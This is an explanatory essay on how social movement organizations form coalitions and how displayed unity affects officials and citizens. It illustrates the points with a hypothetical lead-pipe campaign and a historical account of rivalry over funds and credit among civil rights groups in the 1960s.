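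Moderates can even benefit from a division. In Texas, Holly McCammon and colleagues found that moderate feminists gained access to hostile legislators by presenting themselves as enemies of the movement's radicals and proposing a narrower bill, meant to look mild next to a broad equal rights amendment. Texas later passed the broad amendment. McCammon and colleagues do not recommend this strategy as a first choice, and it would make little sense where officials are already willing to listen to a united movement.

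Whether a split would help the lead-pipe campaign depends largely on whether the League's dissenters would reach anyone new. The campaign may gain more than the League loses if they leave to run blockades and attract people who would never have come to a kitchen meeting. But if they write the same letters to the same parents under a nearly identical name, the campaign will pay for two offices to do the same work.

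## When rival organizations form coalitions

Members who leave the League to start their own group may be working with it again within a year. If the legislature takes up a bill to replace the pipes in schools, the League, Safe Taps, Clean Water Now and the breakaway group will all want it to pass. They can lobby separately or form a coalition, in which organizations pool resources for a shared goal but remain independent.

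### Deciding whether to join

A coalition offers the League a better chance of winning. In return, the League has to share the credit, spend staff time on meetings, give up some control over its demands and appear beside partners whom some of its supporters dislike. It should join if

*p*₁(*V* + *C*₁) − *K* > *p*₀(*V* + *C*₀)

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the bill passes if the League joins, and *p*₀ is the chance if it doesn't. *V* is what the law itself is worth to the League, *C*₁ and *C*₀ are what the credit would be worth in each case, and *K* is the total of the other costs.

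The League values the law at $200,000. It would gain $60,000 in new donations by winning alone, or $20,000 by winning with partners. If its chance of winning is 20 percent alone and 40 percent in the coalition, working alone is worth 0.2 × $260,000, or $52,000, and the coalition is worth 0.4 × $220,000, or $88,000. Joining also costs $15,000 in staff time, the equivalent of $5,000 in compromises over the bill, and $10,000 in lost donations from people who dislike the partners. The League still comes out $6,000 ahead by joining. But if the Copper Brigade joins too and drives away another $10,000 in donations, the League should stay out.

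With these numbers, a League that cared only about donations would refuse even a coalition that cost nothing, because it would expect $12,000 from working alone and $8,000 from the coalition.

The League may also be better off letting the others do the work. If they would form the coalition without it and have a 35 percent chance of winning, the League can expect $70,000 from staying out, even if it gets no credit, compared with $58,000 after costs from joining. If every group reasons this way, the coalition never forms.

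The evidence that coalitions improve the chance of winning is fairly limited. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of the research, describes Paul Almeida's comparison of campaigns against free-market reforms in five Latin American countries, in which movements did better where activists formed broad coalitions. In another study, of 14 protest events, more people turned out when one organization led the planning and the others concentrated on recruiting. However, groups may find partners more easily when victory already looks likely, so some of these coalitions may have resulted from good prospects as well as improving them.

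### Threats and opportunities

American campaigners for women's suffrage had an obvious potential ally in the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which fought the sale of alcohol. It was the country's largest women's organization by the late nineteenth century (Library of Congress, 2023). Susan B. Anthony, later one of the best-known suffragists, gave a public speech on temperance in 1849. According to UALR's *Woman's Christian Temperance Union and Votes for Women*, many women belonged to both movements.

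Despite these ties, suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union did not work together at first. Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell (2002) studied when they began to do so. According to Van Dyke and Amos's summary of the study, conflicting ideas about the roles of men and women kept them apart until suffragists began to argue that women had special knowledge that politics needed. Threats to their goals also pushed them together.

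The alliance with prohibitionists had a drawback for suffragists. Women were among the most vocal advocates of prohibition in Oregon, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Coalitions and Related Movements*, so a man who wanted to keep his saloon open had a reason to vote against women's suffrage.

Nella Van Dyke (2003) studied protests on American college campuses between 1930 and 1990. She found that local threats mainly brought together groups from the same movement, while threats to many kinds of people at once brought together groups from different movements. Organizations that already worked on several issues, such as Students for a Democratic Society, also helped build broad coalitions.

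Suzanne Staggenborg's 1986 study of the American pro-choice movement found that groups worked together when they faced possible cuts to public funding for abortions, but also when states removed anti-abortion laws and there was an opportunity to gain something.

Of the studies Van Dyke and Amos list when they introduce the subject, eleven found that threats encouraged coalitions, three found that opportunities did, and five found that both did. This count can't settle the matter, because a researcher who starts with a coalition can nearly always find some threat that came before it. Studies that also examine times or places without coalitions are more convincing.

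Still, there is good reason to expect threats to work more reliably, because a threat raises the value of winning. If a proposed repeal of existing protections makes the school bill worth $300,000 to the League, the coalition's advantage before costs rises from $36,000 to $56,000, enough to cover the $40,000 cost of working with the Copper Brigade. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women had been divided by class differences but came together when opponents tried to close local abortion clinics.

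An opportunity can improve a group's chances of winning alone as well as with others. If a friendlier legislature gives the League a 50 percent chance by itself and a 60 percent chance in the coalition, acting alone is worth $130,000 and joining is worth $132,000 before costs. Joining would cost the League $30,000 for a gain of $2,000. This may be why studies disagree about how opportunities affect coalitions, since some opportunities make partners necessary and others let each group try to win the credit for itself.

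### Money, beliefs and people in common

A poor organization has the most to gain from sharing an office or a lobbyist, but it may be unable to spare anyone for coalition meetings. Zald and McCarthy expected coalitions to be unlikely when resources were scarce, and most of the later studies in Van Dyke and Amos's review support this. Staggenborg suggests that threats encourage coalitions partly by bringing in donations, because donors give more when a victory or defeat seems close and groups then have less reason to fight over money.

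Groups sometimes work together even when resources are scarce. During a political and economic crisis in Argentina, for example, some women's groups overcame their differences to cooperate. What each partner brings may matter more than how much money they have in total. In Los Angeles, Korean immigrants, who had more money, formed a coalition over public space with African Americans, who had more organizing experience.

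Rivals with the same resources can also cooperate to increase what they share. Ingram and Yue describe hotel managers in Sydney who sent guests to friends' hotels when their own were full. Their friends later returned the favor. Safe Taps and Clean Water Now could similarly pay for a joint advertisement about lead, then compete for the new donors.

A partner with much more money may set the agenda. The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta mainly wanted autonomy and indigenous rights. Clifford Bob found that they instead emphasized environmental damage and economic exploitation to win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, which could help them reach a worldwide audience.

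Researchers disagree about how similar partners' beliefs need to be. McCammon and Van Dyke's 2010 analysis of earlier studies found that compatible beliefs were sometimes enough on their own to produce a coalition. But Jeffrey Haydu's study of the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century found that very different beliefs could help. Western farmers feared big business in the East, the WCTU thought impure food led to drinking, and the National Consumers' League wanted women to protect their households. Each group had its own reason to support the same measures, so none had to persuade the others.

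Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these results by how closely the partners work together. Groups need little agreement to support the same bill, but much more to meet every week and plan events together. The Public Welfare Foundation reached the same conclusion in a later literature review (2025), which also cites research from 2020 in which people forming coalitions preferred partners who shared their beliefs and offered them better terms. So the finding that shared beliefs help has held up, but the stronger claim that every coalition needs them has not.

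Groups that agree may still not cooperate unless somebody introduces them. When day care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organizations did not join them, partly because nobody inside those organizations made the case for the strikers. *Coalition work among environmental groups*, a survey of group leaders, found that organizations were more likely to join coalitions when their leaders were professionals with ties to other movement organizations.

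Personal ties also influenced who worked with whom before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. A coalition called ANSWER was organizing large marches, but some peace activists wanted an alternative. "ANSWER's monopoly has to be broken," David McReynolds of the War Resisters League said in The Nation's *A Hundred Peace Movements Bloom*. Groups that came to ANSWER's big march used the occasion to start a rival coalition, United for Peace. Another coalition, Win Without War, announced its formation in December 2002 with the National Council of Churches and more than a hundred celebrities.

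Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer later traced which organizations joined Win Without War and found that earlier collaborations and the connections of just five activists explained the membership. People with similar politics tend to know each other, so it is hard to separate the effect of friendship from that of agreement. But an organizer who wants Safe Taps in a coalition should probably ask someone its director already trusts to call.

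### Cooperative differentiation

An organization that joins a coalition can become harder to tell apart from its partners, which is dangerous if it depends on donations. American peace groups faced this problem in the 1980s, when they lobbied Congress over nuclear weapons. Cortright's *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024) covers their legislative work, including the campaign to stop the MX, then a new long-range missile.

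Will Hathaway and David Meyer, who studied this peace lobby, called the groups' solution "cooperative differentiation." The groups coordinated their lobbying and showed officials a common front, while each presented a separate identity to its own donors.

The lead-pipe groups could do the same. They would first agree on one version of the school bill and one list of undecided legislators. The League would visit legislators with young children, and the Law Centre would visit the lawyers on the committee. Each group would then write to its own supporters, the League about parents' testimony and the Law Centre about a clause that could survive a court challenge. Donors would have a reason to support both groups, and no legislator would hear two different demands.

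This arrangement lets the groups divide credit without agreeing on what share each deserves, but it does not remove their rivalry. Van Dyke and Amos cite Hathaway and Meyer's finding that coalitions can drain their members' resources and increase competition between them. Groups that work side by side learn one another's methods and may end up courting the same people.

Cooperative differentiation works best when the groups differ in emphasis, but it becomes deceptive when they tell different audiences incompatible things. If Clean Water Now signs a joint letter that accepts ten years and tells donors it will never accept more than two, neither its partners nor its donors can rely on it. The peace groups of the 1980s sent many of their appeals by post, and officials were unlikely to see most of them. Today a donor can easily forward an email to the ministry, so groups have to assume that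 each audience will read what they tell the other.

### Single events and lasting alliances

Organizations that would never sign a joint program may still agree to a joint march. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, distinguish event coalitions, formed for one protest, from enduring coalitions, in which organizations keep working together over time. They studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle and, unlike many researchers, included failed attempts to form coalitions as well as successful ones.

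Levi and Murphy concluded that common interests and a common way of describing the problem were necessary but not sufficient for a coalition. Representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and they had to promise credibly to deliver what they had offered and to settle disputes.

A march against lead pipes could fail even if everyone wanted it, because the League's parents won't bring their children unless they believe the Copper Brigade's promise not to block the road. The Brigade could make its promise more believable by letting League members act as marshals and by agreeing to hold its blockade on another day. That may be enough for one afternoon, but in an enduring coalition the League would have to worry about what the Brigade does every day, and the partners would need rules for choosing demands, spending money and speaking to reporters.

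Those rules can conflict with a group's principles. Some feminist organizations like those Gretchen Arnold studied wanted all members to share in every decision, while a coalition usually needs each organization to send one person who can speak for it. The representative either commits members who haven't been consulted or keeps asking the other groups to wait.

### How coalitions end

An event coalition is supposed to end, so it hasn't failed when its members go home. Enduring coalitions often end when the threat that created them seems to disappear. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas studied the American antiwar movement between 2007 and 2009. After the Democrats won the White House, many Democrats left the movement because they had seen Republican leadership as the problem, and an antiwar coalition dissolved even though the wars continued. Politics Outdoors' *Where's the peace movement?* (2012)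 also blames the volunteer army, which let most Americans ignore the fighting. But the army was already a volunteer force when the movement was large, so this can't explain why the movement declined when it did.

Coalitions can also lose the money and staff that hold them together. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years, with unions supplying support staff and ways to communicate. Brian Obach found that it collapsed after those resources declined, and that disagreements and poor communication also contributed. In the 1960s, distance made communication harder between activists in Northern Ireland and their American supporters, who sometimes learned about their partners' protests from the newspaper.

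Victory can break up a coalition by making an old disagreement matter more. In the early 1970s, Feminists for Life worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and against sexual and domestic violence, although they disagreed about abortion. After the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, the issue became central to feminism, and other feminist groups had a victory to defend. Feminists for Life, which still opposed abortion, had increasing trouble finding feminist partners.

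Good management can keep some disputes from ending a coalition. Zack, Smithson-Stanley and colleagues reviewed research on political and business partnerships, and they recommend democratic governance, regular learning, clear roles and trusting relationships. In one interfaith coalition that Van Dyke and Amos describe, grassroots supporters met to question the people who had acted on the coalition's behalf. Such meetings take time, but they give members a place to object before they leave the coalition.

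The lead-pipe groups would also benefit from deciding before the vote what they will do if they win. Once the school bill passes, Safe Taps may want to celebrate, Clean Water Now may want to start on household pipes, and the League's parents may be exhausted. But the ministry will still have to write the rules and inspect the schools. If the groups can't agree to do everything together, they could end the larger coalition and have two or three of them monitor the ministry.

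## What displayed unity tells officials and the public

When the lead-pipe groups agree on one version of the school bill before they visit legislators, they hope officials will take a united movement more seriously than a divided one. The sociologist Charles Tilly made a broader version of this claim in *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004), where he described movements as publicly displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC). Marchers show worthiness by behaving calmly, unity by chanting the same slogan, numbers by filling the street, and commitment by persisting when it requires sacrifice.

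These displays are more about the marchers than about their demand. Wouters and Walgrave (2015) explain that Tilly separated claims about what a movement wants from claims about who its members are and whom they know, and that WUNC belongs with the claims about who they are. Tilly also thought of WUNC as a performance, in which appearance matters more than reality.

### Why an official would care about unity

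Suppose 10,000 voters each support one of the lead-pipe groups, and the school bill would lose the water minister 7,000 votes among people who object to the expense. If every group accepts the bill and its supporters reward her for it, she has a net gain of 3,000 votes. But if Clean Water Now persuades its 4,000 supporters that the bill is a betrayal, she gains only 6,000 votes and has a net loss of 1,000. The bill and the number of people who care about lead are the same in both cases. Unity matters to her because it suggests that one concession will satisfy all the groups.

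Displayed unity also suggests that the demand will last. If people march for five different reasons, a minister can wait for them to drift apart or deal with whichever complaint is easiest to resolve. A crowd with one message looks as though someone organized it and could do so again. That organizer can mobilize voters against the minister, but can also negotiate a deal and get supporters to accept it.

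### The experiment with Belgian politicians

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested Tilly's idea on 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and 6 party leaders. Sixty-five percent of those they approached took part. Between March and May 2015, interviewers visited the politicians in their Brussels offices and showed each of them two fictional television news reports, about a minute long, on a march for a shorter and clearer asylum procedure.

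The marchers' main demand was the same in every report, but the voiceover and footage varied on five cues. In the united version, everybody had come for the same reason, while in the other, some marchers wanted a clearer asylum policy and others wanted peace in Syria. The crowd was either about 500, fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, more than expected. The marchers either stayed calm or broke shop windows, and they either had another march planned for the following week or had no plans. To vary diversity, either only Afghan and African asylum seekers marched, or Belgians and various associations joined them. This gave 32 versions, and each politician saw two that were opposites on every cue.

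After each report, the politicians answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10. Two measured how important they found the issue, two measured how much they sympathized and agreed with the marchers, and two measured whether they would consider taking a public stance or formal action, such as asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points each cue added. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

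| Cue | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Unity | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Numbers | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Only unity and numbers affected all three outcomes. Diversity had no significant effect. The standard errors are about a tenth of a point, which is too large to tell whether unity matters more or less than numbers.

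All these effects are small compared with the effect of politicians' existing beliefs. Average agreement was 6.4 for a march that scored high on all four of Tilly's cues and 5.3 for one that scored low on all four. The statistical model predicted agreement of 8.6 for the most sympathetic type of politician and 2.4 for the least sympathetic. Wouters and Walgrave checked whether the cues worked better on some politicians than on others, such as those on the left or asylum specialists. None of the 48 comparisons was significant, although a sample of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

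Some of the apparent effect of unity may come from the reporter's praise and the extra emphasis on the demand, because the united report also called the marchers' message "crystal clear" and showed only banners about asylum. The politicians also knew that the reports were fictional and saw two contrasting marches in a row, which may have made the differences more noticeable than they would be on the evening news. They stated only what they would consider doing. Still, practically no Belgian politician opposed the divided march's added demand for peace in Syria, so the march seems to have lost support because it mixed messages, not because the added demand was unpopular.

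### Later studies of officials and governments

*Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* (Leuschner, 2024) reports a similar test from 2023, in which 1,003 local politicians responded to written scenarios about housing protests. Peaceful protests made them most willing to listen to protesters, meet them and raise the issue within their party. Large protests made them more likely to talk to party colleagues and to manage the protest with police help. Left-wing politicians were as willing to listen to protesters who squatted in an abandoned house as to peaceful ones, apparently because they expected some of the protesters to be their own voters.

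Wouters and Walgrave thought that a united crowd persuades partly because its message is easy to understand and follow up. In Leuschner's experiment, however, a specific policy demand did no better than an abstract one. She did not vary unity, but her result may mean that clarity matters less than the impression that the whole crowd wants the same thing.

Evidence from real protests also favors agreement. *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes* (Mueller 2022) compared 97 protests in different countries and found that crowds whose members agreed on their demands were more likely to win concessions. This kind of comparison can't easily rule out that crowds agree more easily on modest demands, which governments are also readier to grant. Wouters and Walgrave's experiment avoids that problem by randomly assigning which march looked united. It can't show whether the marchers would have won concessions,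 which Mueller did measure, so the two studies are more convincing together than either is alone.

Whether larger numbers help protesters is less settled. In *Friday on My Mind*, Butcher and Pinckney (2022) examined protests outside the West. People may turn out because they expect a government to give in, so the study used the extra turnout on Fridays, which should be unrelated to the chance of success. Larger protests were less likely to win concessions. Butcher and Pinckney suggest that governments respond to protests they did not anticipate, because those provide new information about how secure the government is.

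Surprise may also explain some of what Wouters and Walgrave found, since their large march was always larger than expected. Surprise could matter for unity too. If Safe Taps and the Parents' Water League sign every letter together, the minister learns little from the next one. She would learn more from a letter that Safe Taps signed with the Copper Brigade, because the two rarely agree.

### What persuades citizens

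Wouters (2019), in *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, showed manipulated news reports to ordinary citizens in two experiments, one in Belgium about asylum seekers and one in the United States about Black Lives Matter protests against police brutality. In both, people were more supportive when the reports showed the marchers as united, well behaved and diverse. As with the politicians, citizens' earlier opinions strongly influenced their responses.

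Diversity here means a mix of participants, such as young and old or rich and poor, while unity means that they want the same thing. Wouters expected diversity to help because more viewers would see someone like themselves in the crowd. The American experiment partly supported this, because some of the effect of the cues came from viewers identifying more with the marchers. Levine's *the value of diversity and discussion within social movements* reports that the presence of white participants made the protests more appealing to white viewers but did not change Black viewers' opinions. Levine finds this troubling, since oppressed people sometimes have good reasons to act on their own.

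Diversity affected citizens but not politicians, perhaps because citizens can respond to a familiar face, while politicians may be thinking about how many votes are at stake. But the studies differed in other ways too, and nobody gave both groups the same test at the same time.

*How Tilly's WUNC Works* extends the argument from sympathy to willingness to join. In three online experiments, movements that combined a single issue with a varied membership scored higher on a new WUNC scale, and people were more inclined to take part in them. Other research also supports the finding about good behavior. In all six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), actions such as blocking highways or vandalizing property reduced support for the movement, and in five of them they also reduced support for its central cause.

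### Agreement, joint positions and silence

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether the people at one protest agree. A movement leader who asks for unity often wants something else, such as for separate organizations to agree on a demand, or for those that disagree to keep quiet about it.

Either kind of unity can exist without the other. The League's parents could march behind a single banner while Clean Water Now tells reporters that the school bill is worthless. Or every group could endorse the bill while the marchers carry placards about schools, household pipes and water prices. If Clean Water Now dislikes the bill but says nothing, the minister sees what she would see if it agreed. She learns of the disagreement only after she has passed the law, when Clean Water Now denounces it and she loses the votes she expected to gain. She would then have good reason to distrust the groups'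 next joint letter.

Movements sometimes claim more unity than they have. *We Won't Be Divided, We Stand United!* (2024) analyzed 2,849 social media posts by 186 organizations about 232 street protests in Brussels. About two-thirds of the posts claimed diversity or one of Tilly's four qualities. Organizations often claimed unity, and their claims did not always match what had happened at the protest. Reporters can add to the appearance of unity because headlines typically simplify what protesters want, as Mueller told Macalester College.

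None of the experiments above showed politicians a disagreement between organizations, so we can't use them to estimate how much a public quarrel between Safe Taps and Clean Water Now would hurt the bill. The harm could easily be greater than the third of a point that Wouters and Walgrave found, because their marchers did not contradict each other. Somebody who wants peace in Syria can also want a better asylum procedure, but a legislator cannot satisfy both a group that wants the school bill passed and one that wants it defeated. On the other hand, officials may expect rival organizations to disagree, and think no worse of a cause when they do.

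Older research comes somewhat closer, though it mostly concerns how focused a message is. Wouters and Walgrave cite Magali Fassiotto and Sarah Soule, who found that women's protests with focused messages were more likely to attract attention in Congress. In William Gamson's study of American challenging groups, those with a single issue succeeded more often than those with several.

In *An Experimental Test on the Effects of Digital Framing Disputes*, Trahan notes that arguments within organizations over how to define a problem have damaged people's opinions of those organizations and made it harder to keep supporters active, but that most of this research consists of case studies of in-person meetings. Trahan used a survey experiment to study such disputes online. People may judge a group with internal quarrels more harshly than two groups that openly disagree, since the first looks badly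 run.

In a direct test, researchers could show legislators the same bill with a joint letter from two groups, a letter from only one of them, or letters in which the two disagree. The groups could disagree about the bill itself in some versions and only about tactics in others.

### Reasons to let differences show

Open disagreement can make later agreement more persuasive. Suppose the minister has no idea whether water companies could replace the pipes in every school within five years. Three groups study the question, and each has a 70 percent chance of getting it right. If they work independently and all conclude that the companies could do it, she can be about 93 percent sure. But if the other two repeat Safe Taps's conclusion, she should be only 70 percent sure. Groups that have disagreed in public before have at least shown her that they don't always copy one another.

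When independent groups make the same claim, their agreement helps an official judge whether it is true. Their agreement is less useful to an official who mainly wants to know whether a concession will end the protests, because each group is free to reject the deal.

Differences can also make moderates look reasonable, as they did for the Texas feminists who presented themselves as enemies of the movement's radicals. A contrast with a radical group can make the public feel closer to the moderate one and more willing to support it, while the radicals lose support. Safe Taps benefits from this contrast, but the two groups don't need to attack each other to create it, because the Copper Brigade's blockades already make it obvious.

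The harm done by enforced silence is easier to see from inside the movement. Suppose an engineer at Clean Water Now notices that the school bill would let companies leave the last few feet of lead pipe in the ground. If the group keeps this to itself for the sake of unity, the other groups may spend two years winning a law that does not protect children. Ghaziani and Kretschmer argue that infighting, which typically breaks out in small planning sessions, can reveal the assumptions that brought people into politics. Kretschmer also thinks internal conflict need not do harm and has sometimes propelled movements forward. Levine goes further and argues that a diverse movement has to promote discussion among its members to keep them united.

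These are good arguments for allowing disagreement, but most of them don't require groups to air it at a rally. The engineer can raise her objection while the groups are still drafting the bill, and go public if they ignore it. In the Belgian experiment, even an uncontroversial second message at the same march weakened the response, so displaying every difference at once probably weakens it too. As a compromise, Mueller suggests that movements with many demands give each protest a single theme and take up the others in turn. That would suit the League and a tenants' group that both want their pipes replaced first, provided the group that goes second trusts the other to come back and march with it.

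## Rivalry over funds and credit in the American civil rights movement

About 250,000 people marched peacefully in the March on Washington on August 28, 1963, which the NAACP, CORE, SCLC and SNCC all sponsored. Few American movements have matched its display of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. But earlier that summer Roy Wilkins, the NAACP's leader, had complained in public that the other organizations got the publicity while his paid the bills. The president of a foundation had also proposed a joint fund to stop the groups from squabbling over donations.

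### The four organizations

The NAACP membership figure in this table comes from Time's *The Big Five in Civil Rights*, published that June. Most of the other entries follow *New Currents in the Civil Rights Movement* (1963) by August Meier, a historian who had watched the protests in Maryland firsthand and talked to NAACP and CORE officials.

| | Founded | Main methods | Supporters in 1963 | Money in 1963 |
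|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP | 1909 | Lawsuits, lobbying, voter registration | 400,000 members in 1,200 chapters | Among the two wealthiest, with its former legal arm |
| CORE | 1942 | Sit-ins, pickets, boycotts | Local chapters, mostly northern | Chronically short |
| SCLC | 1957 | Mass demonstrations, training for voter registration | Affiliated local groups | The best funded of the direct-action groups |
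| SNCC | 1960 | Sit-ins, voter registration in the Deep South | Students and about 90 field workers | Little more than $100,000 a year |

The NAACP saw direct action, such as sit-ins and marches, as a useful technique, while the other three groups made it their main work. NAACP leaders also tended to think that paid professionals should stay out of jail. The other groups expected leaders to go to jail with their followers and stay there, so it was significant that Wilkins got himself arrested in Jackson, Mississippi, in 1963.

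SNCC consisted mostly of southern Black college students and recent graduates, according to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023). Its field workers lived on subsistence pay, and much of its money came from white students in the North. In 1961 it took a $5,000 grant from the Southern Conference Education Fund. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* recounts that conservatives disliked the fund because communists had helped to found it. The NAACP had far more members and donors to reassure, so it would have risked more by accepting the money.

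The Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)* explains that CORE was a federation of autonomous chapters. The group was mostly white when it began, and in 1960 perhaps a third of its members were Black.

Many people belonged to more than one organization. Zald and McCarthy, citing August Meier and Elliott Rudwick's history of CORE, note that some southern chapters of CORE and the NAACP had almost the same members. Activists in Durham, North Carolina, called themselves "NAACP-CORE," and in June 1963 CORE elected Durham's NAACP lawyer, Floyd McKissick, as its national chairman.

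### Wilkins's letter about the sit-ins

On February 1, 1960, Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a whites-only lunch counter. Students across the South copied them, and the established organizations hurried to help. In April SCLC sponsored a conference in Raleigh at which the students founded SNCC. James Lawson, a minister who taught nonviolent methods, spoke there, and *The New York Times* quoted him as calling the NAACP "a fund-raising agency" that had neglected its best resource, a disciplined people.

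In *From Roy Wilkins*, a private letter to Martin Luther King, Wilkins (1960) answered with a list of what the NAACP had done. Its Memphis branch alone had put up $3,400 in bail. The NAACP had also supplied bail in Orangeburg and arranged it for students in Baton Rouge, and its former legal arm had brought lawyers together to plan the students' defense. He admitted that the NAACP had not started the wave of sit-ins, but said neither had SCLC or CORE. He also claimed a successful 1958 sit-in in Oklahoma City for the NAACP. Lawson had in fact run workshops for the young people who carried it out.

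King sent Lawson a copy of the letter and met Wilkins in Atlanta on May 7. Lawson then wrote that his speech was not an attack on the NAACP, but Wilkins refused to accept this. The letter did not settle who deserved credit, but it led the leaders to talk within two weeks. Ella Baker of SCLC had already assured reporters that the organizations were not fighting.

### The Freedom Rides and the bill for Louisville

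In May 1961 CORE sent Black and white passengers south by bus to challenge segregation at bus stations. Mobs attacked them in Alabama, and the ride stalled until students from Nashville took it over. When leaders of CORE and SCLC later wanted to stop, the students insisted on sending more riders to Jackson, where police arrested over 300 people.

The NAACP strained its resources to defend arrested CORE members, under the domain agreement that Zald and McCarthy cite. But CORE received most of the credit for the Freedom Rides, and Meier thought the rides had revived an organization that seemed to be dying.

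The organizations clashed when they did similar work. After the Freedom Rides, the NAACP and SNCC each ran a short protest campaign in Jackson and then disagreed over which deserved the credit. In New York, CORE and the NAACP jointly picketed a hospital construction site to win skilled jobs for Black workers, and they too disagreed over credit.

The dispute in Louisville, Kentucky, was also about money. The local NAACP branch did nothing during the sit-ins of 1960 until a tiny CORE group began to protest. A joint committee then led a campaign, with a boycott, parades and mass arrests, that desegregated the whole downtown. Most of the demonstrators belonged to the NAACP, and the campaign cost its branch about $6,000, but other groups got much of the credit. Wilkins still resented this in 1963. "The other organizations furnish the noise and get the publicity," he said in remarks that Time reported.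 He also objected to people treating the NAACP as if it were old and "sitting in the corner knitting."

Meier thought the Louisville campaign needed the NAACP's money, CORE's prodding, the energy of the young protesters and a gifted organizer who sat on the NAACP's board but did not speak for the branch. If so, each organization could truthfully say the victory depended on its contribution. Officials of both CORE and the NAACP told him they needed full credit for their work because a good public image attracted members and funds.

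### Albany, Birmingham and the pressure to match a rival

SNCC organizers began working in Albany, Georgia, in the autumn of 1961 and helped local groups form a coalition. King arrived in December and drew national attention, which some SNCC workers resented because they had been there first. The campaign filled the jails but failed to desegregate the city. Time wrote that SCLC afterwards seemed almost ready to go out of business.

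In April 1963 SCLC began demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, where its local affiliate had campaigned for years. Activists told Meier that King had not decided to use children in the marches. In this account, one of King's younger aides and a CORE representative recruited the children while King was away, then led them out of the church while he was still questioning the plan. Television footage of police dogs and fire hoses turned on the young marchers shocked the country, and King again became the movement's best-known leader.

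That reputation brought in donations. Many activists believed that King raised a great deal of money and that SCLC spent most of it on overhead. SCLC had about half a dozen field workers, while SNCC had dozens on a small budget. This complaint came from rivals rather than an audit, and SCLC also had to pay for marches and King's travel. Students also said that King stayed in jail only as long as he needed to get publicity.

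Birmingham also put pressure on the NAACP, which began its own major campaign in Jackson. Workers from SNCC and CORE came to help but eventually withdrew because the NAACP would not hold continuous mass demonstrations. In July the NAACP's convention endorsed direct action, gave its youth groups more autonomy and recommended a procedure for removing inactive branch officials.

Meier concluded that rivalry was "an essential ingredient" of the protests, because each organization worked harder and looked for new programs to outdo the others. He thought a nasty contest in Philadelphia over who could win more skilled jobs for Black workers had produced faster progress than cooperation would have. He made this judgment while events were still unfolding and did not compare cities where the groups got along. He also gave other reasons for the surge in protest, including unemployment, the slow results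 of lawsuits and the example of newly independent African nations.

His argument is most convincing about the NAACP. Its young members could work for other groups instead, and youth leaders in North Carolina had considered moving to CORE together. This resembles outbidding, except that the NAACP was copying its rivals' tactics and did not have to adopt a more extreme goal.

### The Council for United Civil Rights Leadership

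Stephen Currier was president of the Taconic Foundation, which supported civil rights work. In June 1963 he invited the leaders of the main organizations to New York and, according to the historian John Kirk, proposed a council that would collect donations and distribute them among the groups. The leaders were also discussing what became the March on Washington. On July 3 the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership announced its formation in *Seven organizations collaborate on desegregation activities* (1963). The seven were the four groups above, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the National Urban League and the National Council of Negro Women.

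Malcolm X described the meeting in a speech that November, which Subrealism (2017) reprints in part. He said Currier warned the leaders that they were destroying the movement by fighting over money from white liberals. He put the offer at $800,000 immediately and another $700,000 after the march. His account is hostile, since he wanted to show that white money had tamed a march that began as a threat to shut down Washington. But he and Kirk agree that the council was meant to end a quarrel over funds.

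The organizations still had to divide the money. Dividing it by existing budgets would have favored the NAACP and the Urban League, while dividing it by the number of workers in dangerous places would have favored SNCC. Either rule would have been easy to defend but would have left somebody feeling cheated. A donor who wanted to support only SNCC also had a reason to keep giving to it directly.

A joint fund also could not settle which of them had achieved more. James Farmer, CORE's national director, later recalled Wilkins telling King that a lawsuit had desegregated Montgomery's buses, and that the 1955–1956 boycott that made King famous had not desegregated a single one. Wilkins had a point, since the boycott succeeded only after NAACP lawyers won a court ruling. King replied that the movement needed both kinds of action.

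The council's members also remained free to choose their own tactics. In the summer of 1964, the NAACP, SCLC and the Urban League backed a halt to demonstrations until after the November election to avoid endangering civil rights legislation or helping their opponents. Rustin Center's *SNCC and CORE Reject Protest Moratorium at New York Strategy Meeting* describes how SNCC and CORE refused, arguing that the fight against injustice in places such as the Mississippi Delta could not be postponed.

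By 1966 the groups disagreed about much more than tactics, and they seemed unlikely to all raise money under one name. Currier died in January 1967, when his plane disappeared over the Caribbean, and the council ended before 1970.

### Mississippi and Selma

In Mississippi the organizations created a joint body, the Council of Federated Organizations (COFO), to run voter registration drives and distribute grants for them. SNCC provided most of the workers, CORE took charge of one part of the state, and a local NAACP leader, Aaron Henry, served as president. The arrangement worked reasonably well while the organizations were trying to register voters in the face of violence.

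The COFO coalition broke up over a compromise offered at the 1964 Democratic convention. COFO's activists had formed the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party that year and asked the convention to seat its delegates in place of the all-white official delegation. Democratic leaders offered two seats. Several national civil rights leaders urged the delegates to accept, but they refused, and many in SNCC concluded that their allies cared more about President Lyndon Johnson than about Black Mississippians. The NAACP left COFO the next year.

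SNCC had been organizing in Selma, Alabama, for nearly two years when SCLC arrived in January 1965. On March 7 state troopers beat marchers at the edge of the town. Two days later King led a second march to the same place and turned it around, following an understanding with federal officials that he had not shared with SNCC. SNCC's workers were furious. Lawyers from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then helped win a court order that allowed the march to Montgomery, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August.

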